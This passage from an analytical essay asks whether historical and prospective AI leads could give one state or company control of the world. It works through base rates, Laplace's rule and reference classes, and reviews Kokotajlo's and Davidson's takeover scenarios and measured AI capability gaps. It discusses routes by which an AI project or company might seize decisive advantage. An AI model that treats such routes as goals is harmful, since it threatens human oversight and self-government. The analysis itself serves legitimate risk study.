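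| Dominance of a region | 3 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 15 |
| Control of the world | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

These counts illustrate how such a rate would work and are not a measurement of it. Half the rows contain a question mark, and recoding the disputed results could put the figure for control of one opponent anywhere from 7 to 12 of 20. The regional figure is also too low as a rate, because in most rows the leader faced a single opponent and had no region to dominate.

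In the peer-rival column, the only leaders that gained control were Qin and Napoleon's France. Both led mainly in how they organised armies and taxes, so if only technological and economic leads count, the figure falls from 2 of 5 to 0 of 3.

Duration matters as much as the type of lead. Only four of the eleven cases of control lasted at least 50 years: the Aztecs, the Incas, India and the Sudan. None of these involved a peer rival. Qin would be a fifth case, and one that did involve peer rivals, if the Han dynasty counts as its continuation. Sharman thinks European empires in general came late and did not last very long.

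Who counts as the leader could change the bottom row too. If the industrial nations of the nineteenth century are treated as a single leader, they came fairly close to world control, although AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* points out that they kept one another in check.

### World control: zero successes in how many cases?

A forecaster who has seen no successes would be unwise to put the chance of one at zero. The usual remedy is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose every lead has the same unknown chance *p* of bringing world control, and suppose that before seeing any evidence we think every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of *p* less credible. The average of *p*, weighted by how credible each value now is, gives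 the chance of success in the next case:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. The assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely is called a prior. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure and gives 0.5/(*n* + 1). Another forecaster might think, before looking at the cases, that about one lead in fifty would bring world control, and give that opinion the weight of ten cases. Her estimate would be 0.2/(*n* + 10).

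| Which cases count | *n* | Laplace | Jeffreys | One in fifty, worth ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads with some conceivable route to world control: British industry, the atomic monopoly, the United States after 1991 | 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Separate leads in the table of cases | 10 | 8% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| All rows in that table | 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| A longer list, adding ancient empires and the first holders of other weapons | 50 | 2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

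All twelve estimates come from the same history, in which nobody gained control of the world. Counting 50 cases instead of 3 divides the estimate from Laplace's rule by ten, and with 3 cases the choice of prior changes the estimate by an even larger factor.

Laplace's prior is also strange for this question. With no cases, his rule puts the chance of success at 50%, which is why *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says it typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. *Laplace's Rule of Succession* adds that the rule follows from assuming near-total ignorance but doesn't justify that assumption. Few people who know any history would start by assuming that whoever has a technological or economic lead has a 50% chance of taking over the world.

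Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same difficulty in medicine. They considered a new drug given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The upper limit for the risk ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%, depending on which supposedly neutral prior they used. They concluded that priors meant to carry no information are not neutral when the event has not been observed, and that a forecaster should state and use her existing beliefs.

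They also warn against rounding a risk upward to be safe. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The usual cautious upper limit on the test's false-alarm rate implied a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while their best estimate of that rate implied 5.3%, so the cautious limit would have understated her risk by about two-thirds. If ten leads produced no case of world control, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. But a government that used 26% to be safe would worry more about its rivals' leads and would also see more reason to race for its own.

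Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* shows that the rule's estimates depend on how long a period counts as one trial, especially when there is little evidence. Suppose a state has held a lead for one year without gaining control. The rule gives a 33% chance of control in the coming year if each year is one trial, but 48% if each month is.

### Which class does a lead belong to?

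Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing comparable cases the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it affects everyone who uses probability as a guide, including people who regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief. If these people permit any consistent set of beliefs, their theory gives little advice about what to believe, but if they require beliefs to follow the evidence, they again have to decide which past cases are relevant.

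Consider a forecaster in August 1945 who wanted to know whether the United States would gain control of the Soviet Union. The table has fourteen earlier cases, and she could have used them in at least four ways:

- Of all fourteen leaders, 8 had gained control of an opponent (57%).
- Of the four leaders that faced peer rivals, 2 had done so (50%).
- Of the two that faced peer rivals with a technological or economic lead, neither had (0%).
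- Of the two that faced peer rivals and sought control, both had (100%).

All four classes describe some part of her problem. The narrower ones fit it better but contain only two cases each. Hájek argues that a probability is always relative to a class, so there is no single correct figure. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure she should act on.

### Cases chosen by their outcome

The table includes the famous conquests because they succeeded. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how this kind of selection can mislead. Many scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five governments repressed labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes examined a much larger group of developing countries and found that slow-growing ones had repressed labour just as often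 as fast-growing ones.

She then tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's claim, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats set off social revolutions. Among Latin American countries with the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary, Geddes found seven serious defeats that were not followed by a revolution within twenty years, and only one that fitted the theory. Skocpol had studied contrasting cases for other parts of her argument, but not for this claim.

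De Soto had steel, horses and a captured ruler, as Cortés and Pizarro did, but he failed, so studying only the two successes would be misleading. The table has one row for Florida, but *The Western Invasion* describes at least eight attempts to conquer or settle it between 1513 and 1563, most of them defeated at least partly by the Timucua, Calusa, Apalachee and other peoples. Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North* adds Coronado, who marched north from Mexico in 1540, burned towns and went home without the wealth he wanted. Counting these expeditions separately would lower the rate for control of one opponent from 11 of 20 to 11 of 28, or 39%. Counting Spain's smaller successes separately, such as the conquest of the Muisca, would raise it again.

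Missing failures therefore make the rates for lesser results too high. They also inflate Laplace's figure for world control, since every forgotten lead would add to *n*. The cases may also be missing Europe's wars against the Ottomans. By Sharman's account, European states sent large professional armies into these wars and lost more often than they won. Sharman doesn't think the Europeans had a lead, but anyone who credits them with a gunpowder lead from 1500 onwards has to count those wars.

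A smaller bias works in the opposite direction. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even data covering every country can mislead if what is being studied affected which countries survived. By 1918, when the main dataset on threats begins, European empires had already absorbed most African states. A list of surviving states leaves out many of the leaders' victims, which makes leads look less effective than they were.

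The end date chosen for a case also affects its result. Geddes gives the example of a study of inflation in Chile that stopped in 1961, after two years of fairly stable prices, and concluded that the country was learning to control inflation. Inflation soon rose again. The Florida row ends in 1562, when Philip II gave up on colonising the peninsula. Three years later the Spaniards founded St Augustine and stayed, so a later end date would change the entry from "none" to a limited gain.

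Geddes objects to using studies of successes to test how often an outcome happens, but she thinks they are useful for finding out how it comes about. Kokotajlo's work on the conquistadors does this well.

### Twenty rows, ten leads

The twenty rows contain only ten separate leads. Spanish steel and horses account for four rows, British industry for three, and American precision weapons and airpower since 1991 for four. The cases also influenced one another. Pizarro copied Cortés, and the conquest of India gave Britain soldiers for its war against China.

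Treating the rows as independent makes the estimate for world control too low and understates its uncertainty. Laplace's rule gives 4.5% if we count all twenty rows separately, but 8% if we group them into ten leads. Even ten may overstate the number of independent cases, since four of these leads were American or British and came from overlapping periods of industrial growth.

Grouping the rows by lead changes the results for the lower levels of control even more. Nine of the ten leads gave their holder control of at least one opponent, and so did the tenth, Portugal's, if Malacca counts. A leader with a large advantage could usually find somebody weak enough to subdue, but the same lead often failed against other opponents. Historians are also least likely to remember leads whose holders never subdued anyone.

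### Leads that nobody used

A count of outcomes also misses cases where a leader could have taken control but didn't, and the American nuclear monopoly is the main candidate. A comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that what counts as a decisive advantage depends partly on the holder's values, since a first strike that killed millions of people would have been politically unacceptable. If the United States did have a decisive advantage at some point in the late 1940s or early 1950s, the table should record one case of the capability for world control. Laplace's rule would then give 40% for three cases, 17% for ten and 4% for fifty. Each estimate is about twice what it would be without the recoding, but the recoding is hard to defend for most of the monopoly because the stockpile was small.

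By the table's coding, 11 of the 14 leaders that sought control of an opponent gained it, and none of the six that did not seek control gained it. Wanting control probably matters less than this difference suggests, because governments pick fights they expect to win and historians tend to infer what a government wanted from what it did.

Nobody in the table attempted to control the whole world. If only attempts count, *n* is zero and Laplace's rule gives 50%, which is just its starting assumption. The zero in the bottom row is therefore weak evidence about a leader determined to dominate everyone, and using it there would probably produce too low an estimate. It is better evidence about leads in general. Most leaders had other aims or feared the risks, and a forecaster who doesn't know what the next leader will want should take that into account.

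### Would a past takeover be in the record?

If one state had gained permanent control of the world in 1850, no rival could have taken the lead after that. Anyone who makes this count in a world of many independent states will therefore find zero cases of such control in the bottom row, whatever the true rate was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a similar effect for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Nobody survives the worst of these catastrophes to record them, so the observed frequencies systematically understate the risk. World control would bias the estimate in the same direction, but much less strongly, because historians under a world government could still count one success. The absence of such a success in our history is therefore evidence about the base rate. Laplace's calculation gives the same answer whether or not the series would have stopped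 at the first success.

### Should anyone use the number?

The best reason to use a rate like this is that people will start from something anyway. Without a list of cases, they are likely to start from Cortés or the Gulf War and leave out Florida, Adwa and Berlin. In a seminar reported by FHI, a former research institute at Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord presented Laplace's rule as a simple heuristic for unprecedented events. Used as a heuristic, the rate supports the fairly firm conclusion that this history gives no basis for claiming that a large lead usually brings control of the world. With no successes recorded, none of the twelve estimates is above 20%, and recoding the atomic monopoly as a success raises the highest of Laplace's figures only to 40%.

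The best reason to set the base rate aside is that it leaves out most of what we know. The United States had few bombs, too small an army and no wish to start another war, so it did not conquer the Soviet Union. A forecaster can ask whether each of these reasons would hold for a new lead, and she will learn more from the answers than from counting the case as a zero. Epoch AI likewise thinks that methods that use such knowledge do better in practice than rules that assume ignorance.

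The second argument is stronger for anyone who needs a probability. The counts can show that world control would be exceptional, but we can't use them to tell a 1% chance from a 10% one, because that difference depends almost entirely on which prior and cases we choose.

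## Does faster progress or growth make a smaller lead decisive?

Historical leads lasted years or decades, when technology changed more slowly than some people expect it to with AI. Two writers use this history to predict a different result for AI. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that if progress speeds up enough, a lead of months will be worth as much as a lead of decades was in the age of steam. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI may make large economies grow faster than small ones, so one country could outgrow the rest of the world without fighting.

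### From 30 years to a few months

Kokotajlo wrote his essay, which AI Impacts republished, against a view he kept hearing from other researchers. They expected a "soft takeoff", in which many projects improve AI gradually and learn from one another, so the leader always has rivals just behind it. People who held this view often cited Christiano, who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo accepted that forecast and drew the opposite conclusion:

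1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, it will bring as much change in 3 to 0.3 years as it used to bring in 30. A lead of that length should therefore be enough.
3. A well-funded AI project could build up such a lead and keep it for a few years.

He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in a soft takeoff. He left open whether the project would use that ability.

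### Would 30 years have been enough?

Kokotajlo uses the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

His most specific evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships replaced those within a decade or so, and the Dreadnought later made its own predecessors obsolete. By "obsolete" he means that one new ship could have defeated all the old ones together. Similarly, he claims that fighter aircraft 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited only by their ammunition.

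The American Civil War provides a partial test. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two large wooden warships in an afternoon, while their shot bounced off its armour. The next morning it met the *Monitor*, an ironclad the Union built in a few months, and neither ship could sink the other. Kokotajlo is right that old ships were nearly helpless against new ones. But the *Virginia* was too unseaworthy to leave sheltered water, so it could hardly have hunted down a whole fleet. Limited ammunition would also be a serious constraint on any ship fighting the entire world.

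A country that won at sea and in the air would also have to govern the world's population. Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten any European army of 1910. But to control the world of 1910, it would have had to occupy Russia and cross the Atlantic, while most of its infantry marched and horses pulled most of its guns and supplies. It also imported much of its oil, and the world produced far less oil in 1910 than in 1939.

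No state has ever led its peers by 30 years in everything, so nobody can check the claim directly. But according to Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Soviet economic output in 1950 was about the same as American output in 1913, a lag of 37 years. Yet Soviet-built jet fighters matched the best American ones over Korea that winter, with an engine copied from one that Britain had sold to Moscow. A poorer country can concentrate on weapons and buy or copy what it needs, so a country with a long economic lead may have only a short military lead.

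The second step, that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, has even less evidence. World output grew by about 0.9% a year between 1820 and 1870 and 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973, by the same estimates. If growth measures the pace of progress, a necessary lead of 30 years in the first period would have shrunk to about 6 years in the second. But Britain built the Dreadnought in little more than a year, while the United States took about 20 years to develop the F-22. New ideas don't win wars until somebody has built the weapons, and building the most complex weapons became slower while growth was speeding up. For AI, the necessary lead would shrink in proportion to the speedup in research only if factories and armies sped up as well.

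### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In his third step, Kokotajlo answers the objection that a project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use the public discoveries plus its own, so the one with the largest private hoard can use the most discoveries, even if everyone else together discovers far more. It also makes new discoveries slightly faster than its rivals, so its hoard grows faster than theirs.

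He expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, because the people keeping and stealing them would still be human. Investors could support a project that sold nothing, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind, which he said was losing about a billion dollars a year. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years, which reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

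A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a larger mistake. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose the world makes 100 useful discoveries a year, and a project needs a 30-year lead, or 3,000 discoveries that nobody else has, to gain decisive control. A real project that is three years ahead has 300, one tenth of what it needs. If progress becomes ten times faster, at 1,000 discoveries a year, the 3,000 discoveries represent only three years of progress, as Kokotajlo argued. But the project's 300 discoveries now represent less than four months, so it still has one tenth of what it needs.

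The project will keep discovering things while progress speeds up, so its hoard of ideas will grow. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds before the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project hoards all its ideas. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, most of its acceleration comes from research that speeds up its rival equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

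Kokotajlo gives no equations, but his assumptions lead to simple ones. Let *L* be the number of ideas the leader can use and *F* the number its rival can use. Each makes private discoveries at a rate *a* for every idea it has, and both receive public ideas at a rate *p*:

d*L*/d*t* = *aL* + *p*  and  d*F*/d*t* = *aF* + *p*

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap, *L* − *F*, grows at the rate *a*. If the leader makes a constant share *s* of its new ideas itself, *L* grows at the faster rate *a*/*s*. By the time progress is *R* times faster, the gap in ideas has therefore grown by a factor of *R*ˢ. The gap in time is roughly the gap in ideas divided by the pace of progress, so it has changed by a factor of *R*ˢ/*R*. For a project that starts three years ahead, this gives:

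| Share of new ideas the leader makes itself | Lead when progress is 10 times faster (3 years needed) | Lead when progress is 100 times faster (0.3 years needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 years | 0.05 years |
| 30% | 0.60 years | 0.12 years |
| 50% | 0.95 years | 0.30 years |
| 90% | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |

At ten times the speed, the leader meets the requirement only if it makes all its progress privately. At 100 times, it needs to make about half of its progress privately. The table leaves out leaks, which would lower its figures, and any advantage in money or talent that the leader gains from being ahead, which would raise them.

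Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a project would probably keep its lead. He told a reader that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the lead shrinks automatically when progress is spread over many projects. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads are common. He also thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain one. The table doesn't support this for a company that begins three years ahead, unless its share of the research rises a lot as its lead grows.

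States are better placed than companies to gain a decisive lead, because a large state could do much of the world's research within its borders. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo was thinking of a company that takes over its own government through lobbying and activism rather than war, much as the conquistadors took over states from within. In that case, the size of the company's technological lead might matter less.

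### When the larger economy grows faster

Davidson's argument concerns the economic route to control. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. With AGI and capable robots, a country could spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating as a result, although he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

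Forethought illustrates the argument with this equation, in which *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

The equation makes a country's growth rate equal to *kY*, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose country A begins with an output of $30 trillion and country B with $20 trillion, and *k* is 0.001 per trillion dollars per year:

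| Year | Output of A ($ trillion) | Growth rate of A | Output of B ($ trillion) | Growth rate of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 300% | 59 | 5.9% | 98% |

The equation gives A infinite output four months after the last row, so it can only describe the period before growth reaches physical limits. Davidson thinks those limits are distant and that the economy might eventually double in weeks.

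B is always 16 years and 8 months behind A, but each year of that lead means a larger gap as growth speeds up. Forethought gives a similar example in a footnote. A country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both eventually double their output every two years, the 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much. Kokotajlo's two cars behave in the same way. Both arguments hold if the leader's progress depends on its own resources, and both weaken as the follower gains more from the leader or from a common pool.

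Larger economies have not always grown faster. By Maddison's estimates, China had about a third of world output in 1820, more than six times as much as Britain, yet its output had shrunk by 1870. The United States also pulled far ahead of Britain between 1870 and 1913 from a nearly equal start. Davidson claims only that size will drive growth once machines can replace workers, so these cases don't refute him. But the Industrial Revolution offers little support for his equation, which describes a new kind of economy.

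Aschenbrenner made a simpler version of the argument in Situational Awareness. He thought that growth might reach tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' output would "trounce those behind" within a decade. In this version, the leader grows faster because it alone has the technology. If the United States grew by 30% a year for ten years while everyone else grew by 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 77%. For that to happen, the other countries would have to go without the technology for the whole decade.

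### Could one country start with more than half?

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so the larger trading bloc outgrows the smaller one, even if the largest country is outside it. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, refused to trade, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the world, a country must therefore begin with more than half of world output. It could then stop trading without being outgrown, and threatening to do so would help it demand favourable terms.

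Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States' share of world output above half. He writes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an eightfold rise in its share would give an impossible 200%. Davidson's footnote shows that he instead multiplied the odds, meaning the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1:3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8:3, or about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. This method is reasonable because, for a country as small as Britain, an eightfold rise in the odds is almost the same as an eightfold rise in the share. For the United States, an eightfold rise in the odds would less than triple the share.

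The dates are a bigger problem. The footnote measures Britain's rise from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, but British industrialisation began in the 1760s. The next table starts from different years and uses Maddison's figures. It ends in 1913, the year nearest to 1900 that he gives:

| Starting year | Britain's share of world output | Rise in the share by 1913 | Rise in the odds by 1913 | American share after the same rise in the odds |
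|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 7.3 times | 7.9 times | 72% |
| 1600 | 1.8% | 4.6 times | 4.9 times | 62% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 2.9 times | 3.1 times | 50% |
| 1760 (interpolated) | 3.9% | 2.1 times | 2.2 times | 43% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 35% |

Britain's share of world output had already grown by a factor of two and a half by 1700, before it had any cotton mills. If the United States' share grew as Britain's did from 1760 onwards, it would still be below half of world output, and the larger trading bloc would be the one that excluded the United States. Ending the comparison in 1870, when Britain's share was near its peak, adds only two or three percentage points to each result.

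The early figures are also uncertain. In *The World Economy* (2003), Maddison notes that the most comprehensive evidence from before 1820 is about population. His figures adjust for differences in prices between countries, while the American share of 25% does not. With that adjustment, the United States has about 15% of world output today. From there, an eightfold rise in the odds would bring the American share to 59%, and the rise since 1760 would bring it to about 28%.

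The economic historian Gregory Clark gives a different reason to doubt the comparison. According to Times Higher Education's *Industry in the bedroom, productivity in the mills*, he attributes Britain's rise more to population growth between 1750 and 1870 than to factory productivity. If he is right, Britain's larger share of world output is weaker evidence for the effect of a lead in technology. But his account fits Davidson's mechanism fairly well, since Davidson expects AGI to raise output mainly by adding workers. Davidson's case for an American majority would be stronger if he estimated how many AI workers and robots each country could build.

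He also considers a bloc made up of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, which together produce about 50.5% of world output by his figures. Such a bloc could outgrow everyone else, but its share would fall below half if Japan or Canada stayed out.

### Could the leader afford to cut itself off?

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. For example, chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep the same share of world output, so it would recover first and pull away. It might also avoid the loss by separating gradually or by threatening to end trade to get a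 better deal. Davidson is not convinced that dependence on trade would stop a determined leader, because a few weeks of lost growth would be a small sacrifice for lasting dominance.

That conclusion depends on everyone losing equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the others fall only by half. Each side then produces 20% of the original world output, so the leader no longer has a majority. A country that depends on many foreign suppliers could easily lose more than the others do. The loss would also equal a few weeks of growth only if the economy was already doubling very quickly. If it doubled once a year, the others could have time to overtake the leader while it rebuilt a missing industry.

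Members of a bloc might refuse to exclude anybody, for fear of being excluded later. If 51 of 100 equal participants can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can go on to outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and a single government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson also asks whether a company could outgrow the world by itself. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines. If a company acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories and doubled that capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world. Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, in which case the company would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because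 AI might first improve greatly through better software. He still thinks it unlikely that a company would succeed at this, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

Even a country that outgrew the world might lose its lead once its technology reached a limit and others caught up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. He leaves aside how other countries would respond with force. This is a large omission, because nuclear weapons currently protect Russia from a rival whose economy is more than ten times as large.

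### How quickly would others copy?

Davidson's main reservation is that technology diffuses, because followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by copying. In AI, he points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. He also thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power.

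Physical production would spread the technology further. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by helping manufacturers abroad, such as German firms building robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots there. To keep its lead, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer, as Britain tried to do with its machinery.

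Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks such an effort might come from a small group after a coup, or from the United States and its allies, who might extend their restrictions on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether even this would work.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the forum comments on the essay. He argued that if AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Once AI systems did the research, he added, no people would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. Davidson replied that followers would have good AI too, and that he saw no reason why it would speed up invention more than copying.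 He also thought that most technology spreads through products and publications rather than spies.

Kokotajlo and Davidson found that they had imagined different situations. Kokotajlo had assumed that the follower had no superintelligence, while Davidson had assumed that it was about six months behind. Kokotajlo thought that even a six-month gap would be too much. However, the lead would have to last until progress was that fast, which is the problem he had found in his own argument. In the model above, a country that makes half its progress privately would need to start five years ahead to still be six months ahead when progress was 100 times faster. If it made only a tenth of its progress privately, it would need to start about 32 years ahead.

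Davidson granted that six months could be a huge gap if AI systems were rapidly improving their own software. He guessed the gap might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and agreed that Germany, using Chinese AI, might then copy too slowly. But he expected the burst of software progress to run out, after which followers would soon have almost equally good AI and could catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to go. Kokotajlo expected the software burst and the industrial expansion to overlap, so that the leader would control more than half of the useful economy before anyone caught up with its AI.

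Kokotajlo thought that even a small country such as Israel might manage this with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He started working through a case in which Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and the United States had more than ten times as much, but dropped it because he thought the United States would use its computers to catch up quickly.

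## Which differences between past leads and AI leads matter?

### How large are the leads?

Kokotajlo and Davidson were arguing about a hypothetical six-month lead. America's actual lead over China in AI is now about that long by the most common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research institute Epoch AI produces this index by combining many tests of AI models into one score. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress.

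Leads between companies are shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed 17 times since early 2024, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. Some of these changes replaced one OpenAI model with another, so companies have held the lead somewhat longer than individual models.

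In a table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2, and Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, OpenAI was about ten weeks ahead of Google and less than four months ahead of Meta. The margins of error overlap, so even this order is uncertain.

The best closed models have a longer lead over open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The newer figures below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

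| Leader and follower | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight models, general ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| American over Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
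| American over Chinese models, late 2026 | About 6½ months | 80,000 Hours |

Of the seven military and space technologies compared earlier, only the satellite reached a second country in less time than AI leads last. Judged by length alone, AI leads are less likely to result in control than past leads were, although a month's lead would give a larger advantage if progress sped up.

The argument that an AI lead could bring world control also depends on there being a single leader. A company can act as one, but the leading companies are only weeks or a few months ahead of one another. The United States has a longer lead over China, but several competing companies produce it. The US government could try to combine them, as it combined laboratories and contractors in the Manhattan Project, but most AI funding is now private. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence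 AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

Nobody knows how big a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead, none had a clear answer.

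### What do the measured gaps leave out?

Other measures give different results. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on another index, a gap of 28%. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and the index's methods had changed.

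Gaps in percentage scores are hard to interpret because they can shrink when a test becomes too easy. Two models that score 60% and 80% on a test might have successors that score 96% and 99%, even if the follower is still just as many months behind. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to measuring the gap with any single number, because it hides which abilities the followers have matched.

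Leads measured in months are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months, which corresponds to 8 points on its index. But the best score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Because the best score rises in jumps, the estimate depends on whether one counts back to the date when a closed model first passed the open one or measures how far ahead the newest closed model is. Public tests may also make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers run Chinese models through outside services, some of which make the models perform worse.

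All these figures describe models that people outside the company can test. Companies can use finished models internally before releasing them. If an American company waits four months to release its best model and a Chinese company waits one, a seven-month gap between the releases means the models were finished ten months apart. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the true gap would be smaller than the measured one. Such differences in delay could easily erase or double OpenAI's ten-week lead over Google. Epoch AI's table has a row for one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but no score for it.

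The measured gaps are therefore weakest as evidence about a company or government that wants a decisive advantage, which is the case that matters most. Such a company or government would have good reason to keep its best system to itself, as the companies do in Kokotajlo's scenario.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Of the twenty leaders in the earlier table, only the United States after 1991 faced opponents that could destroy its cities with nuclear weapons throughout its lead, and it did not gain control of Russia or China. For every earlier conqueror, the worst likely result of a failed attack was the loss of an army or, as for Napoleon, a throne. Nuclear weapons therefore make control of the world less likely than most of the historical record suggests. They do much less to protect most countries, which have no nuclear weapons and in many cases no nuclear-armed ally.

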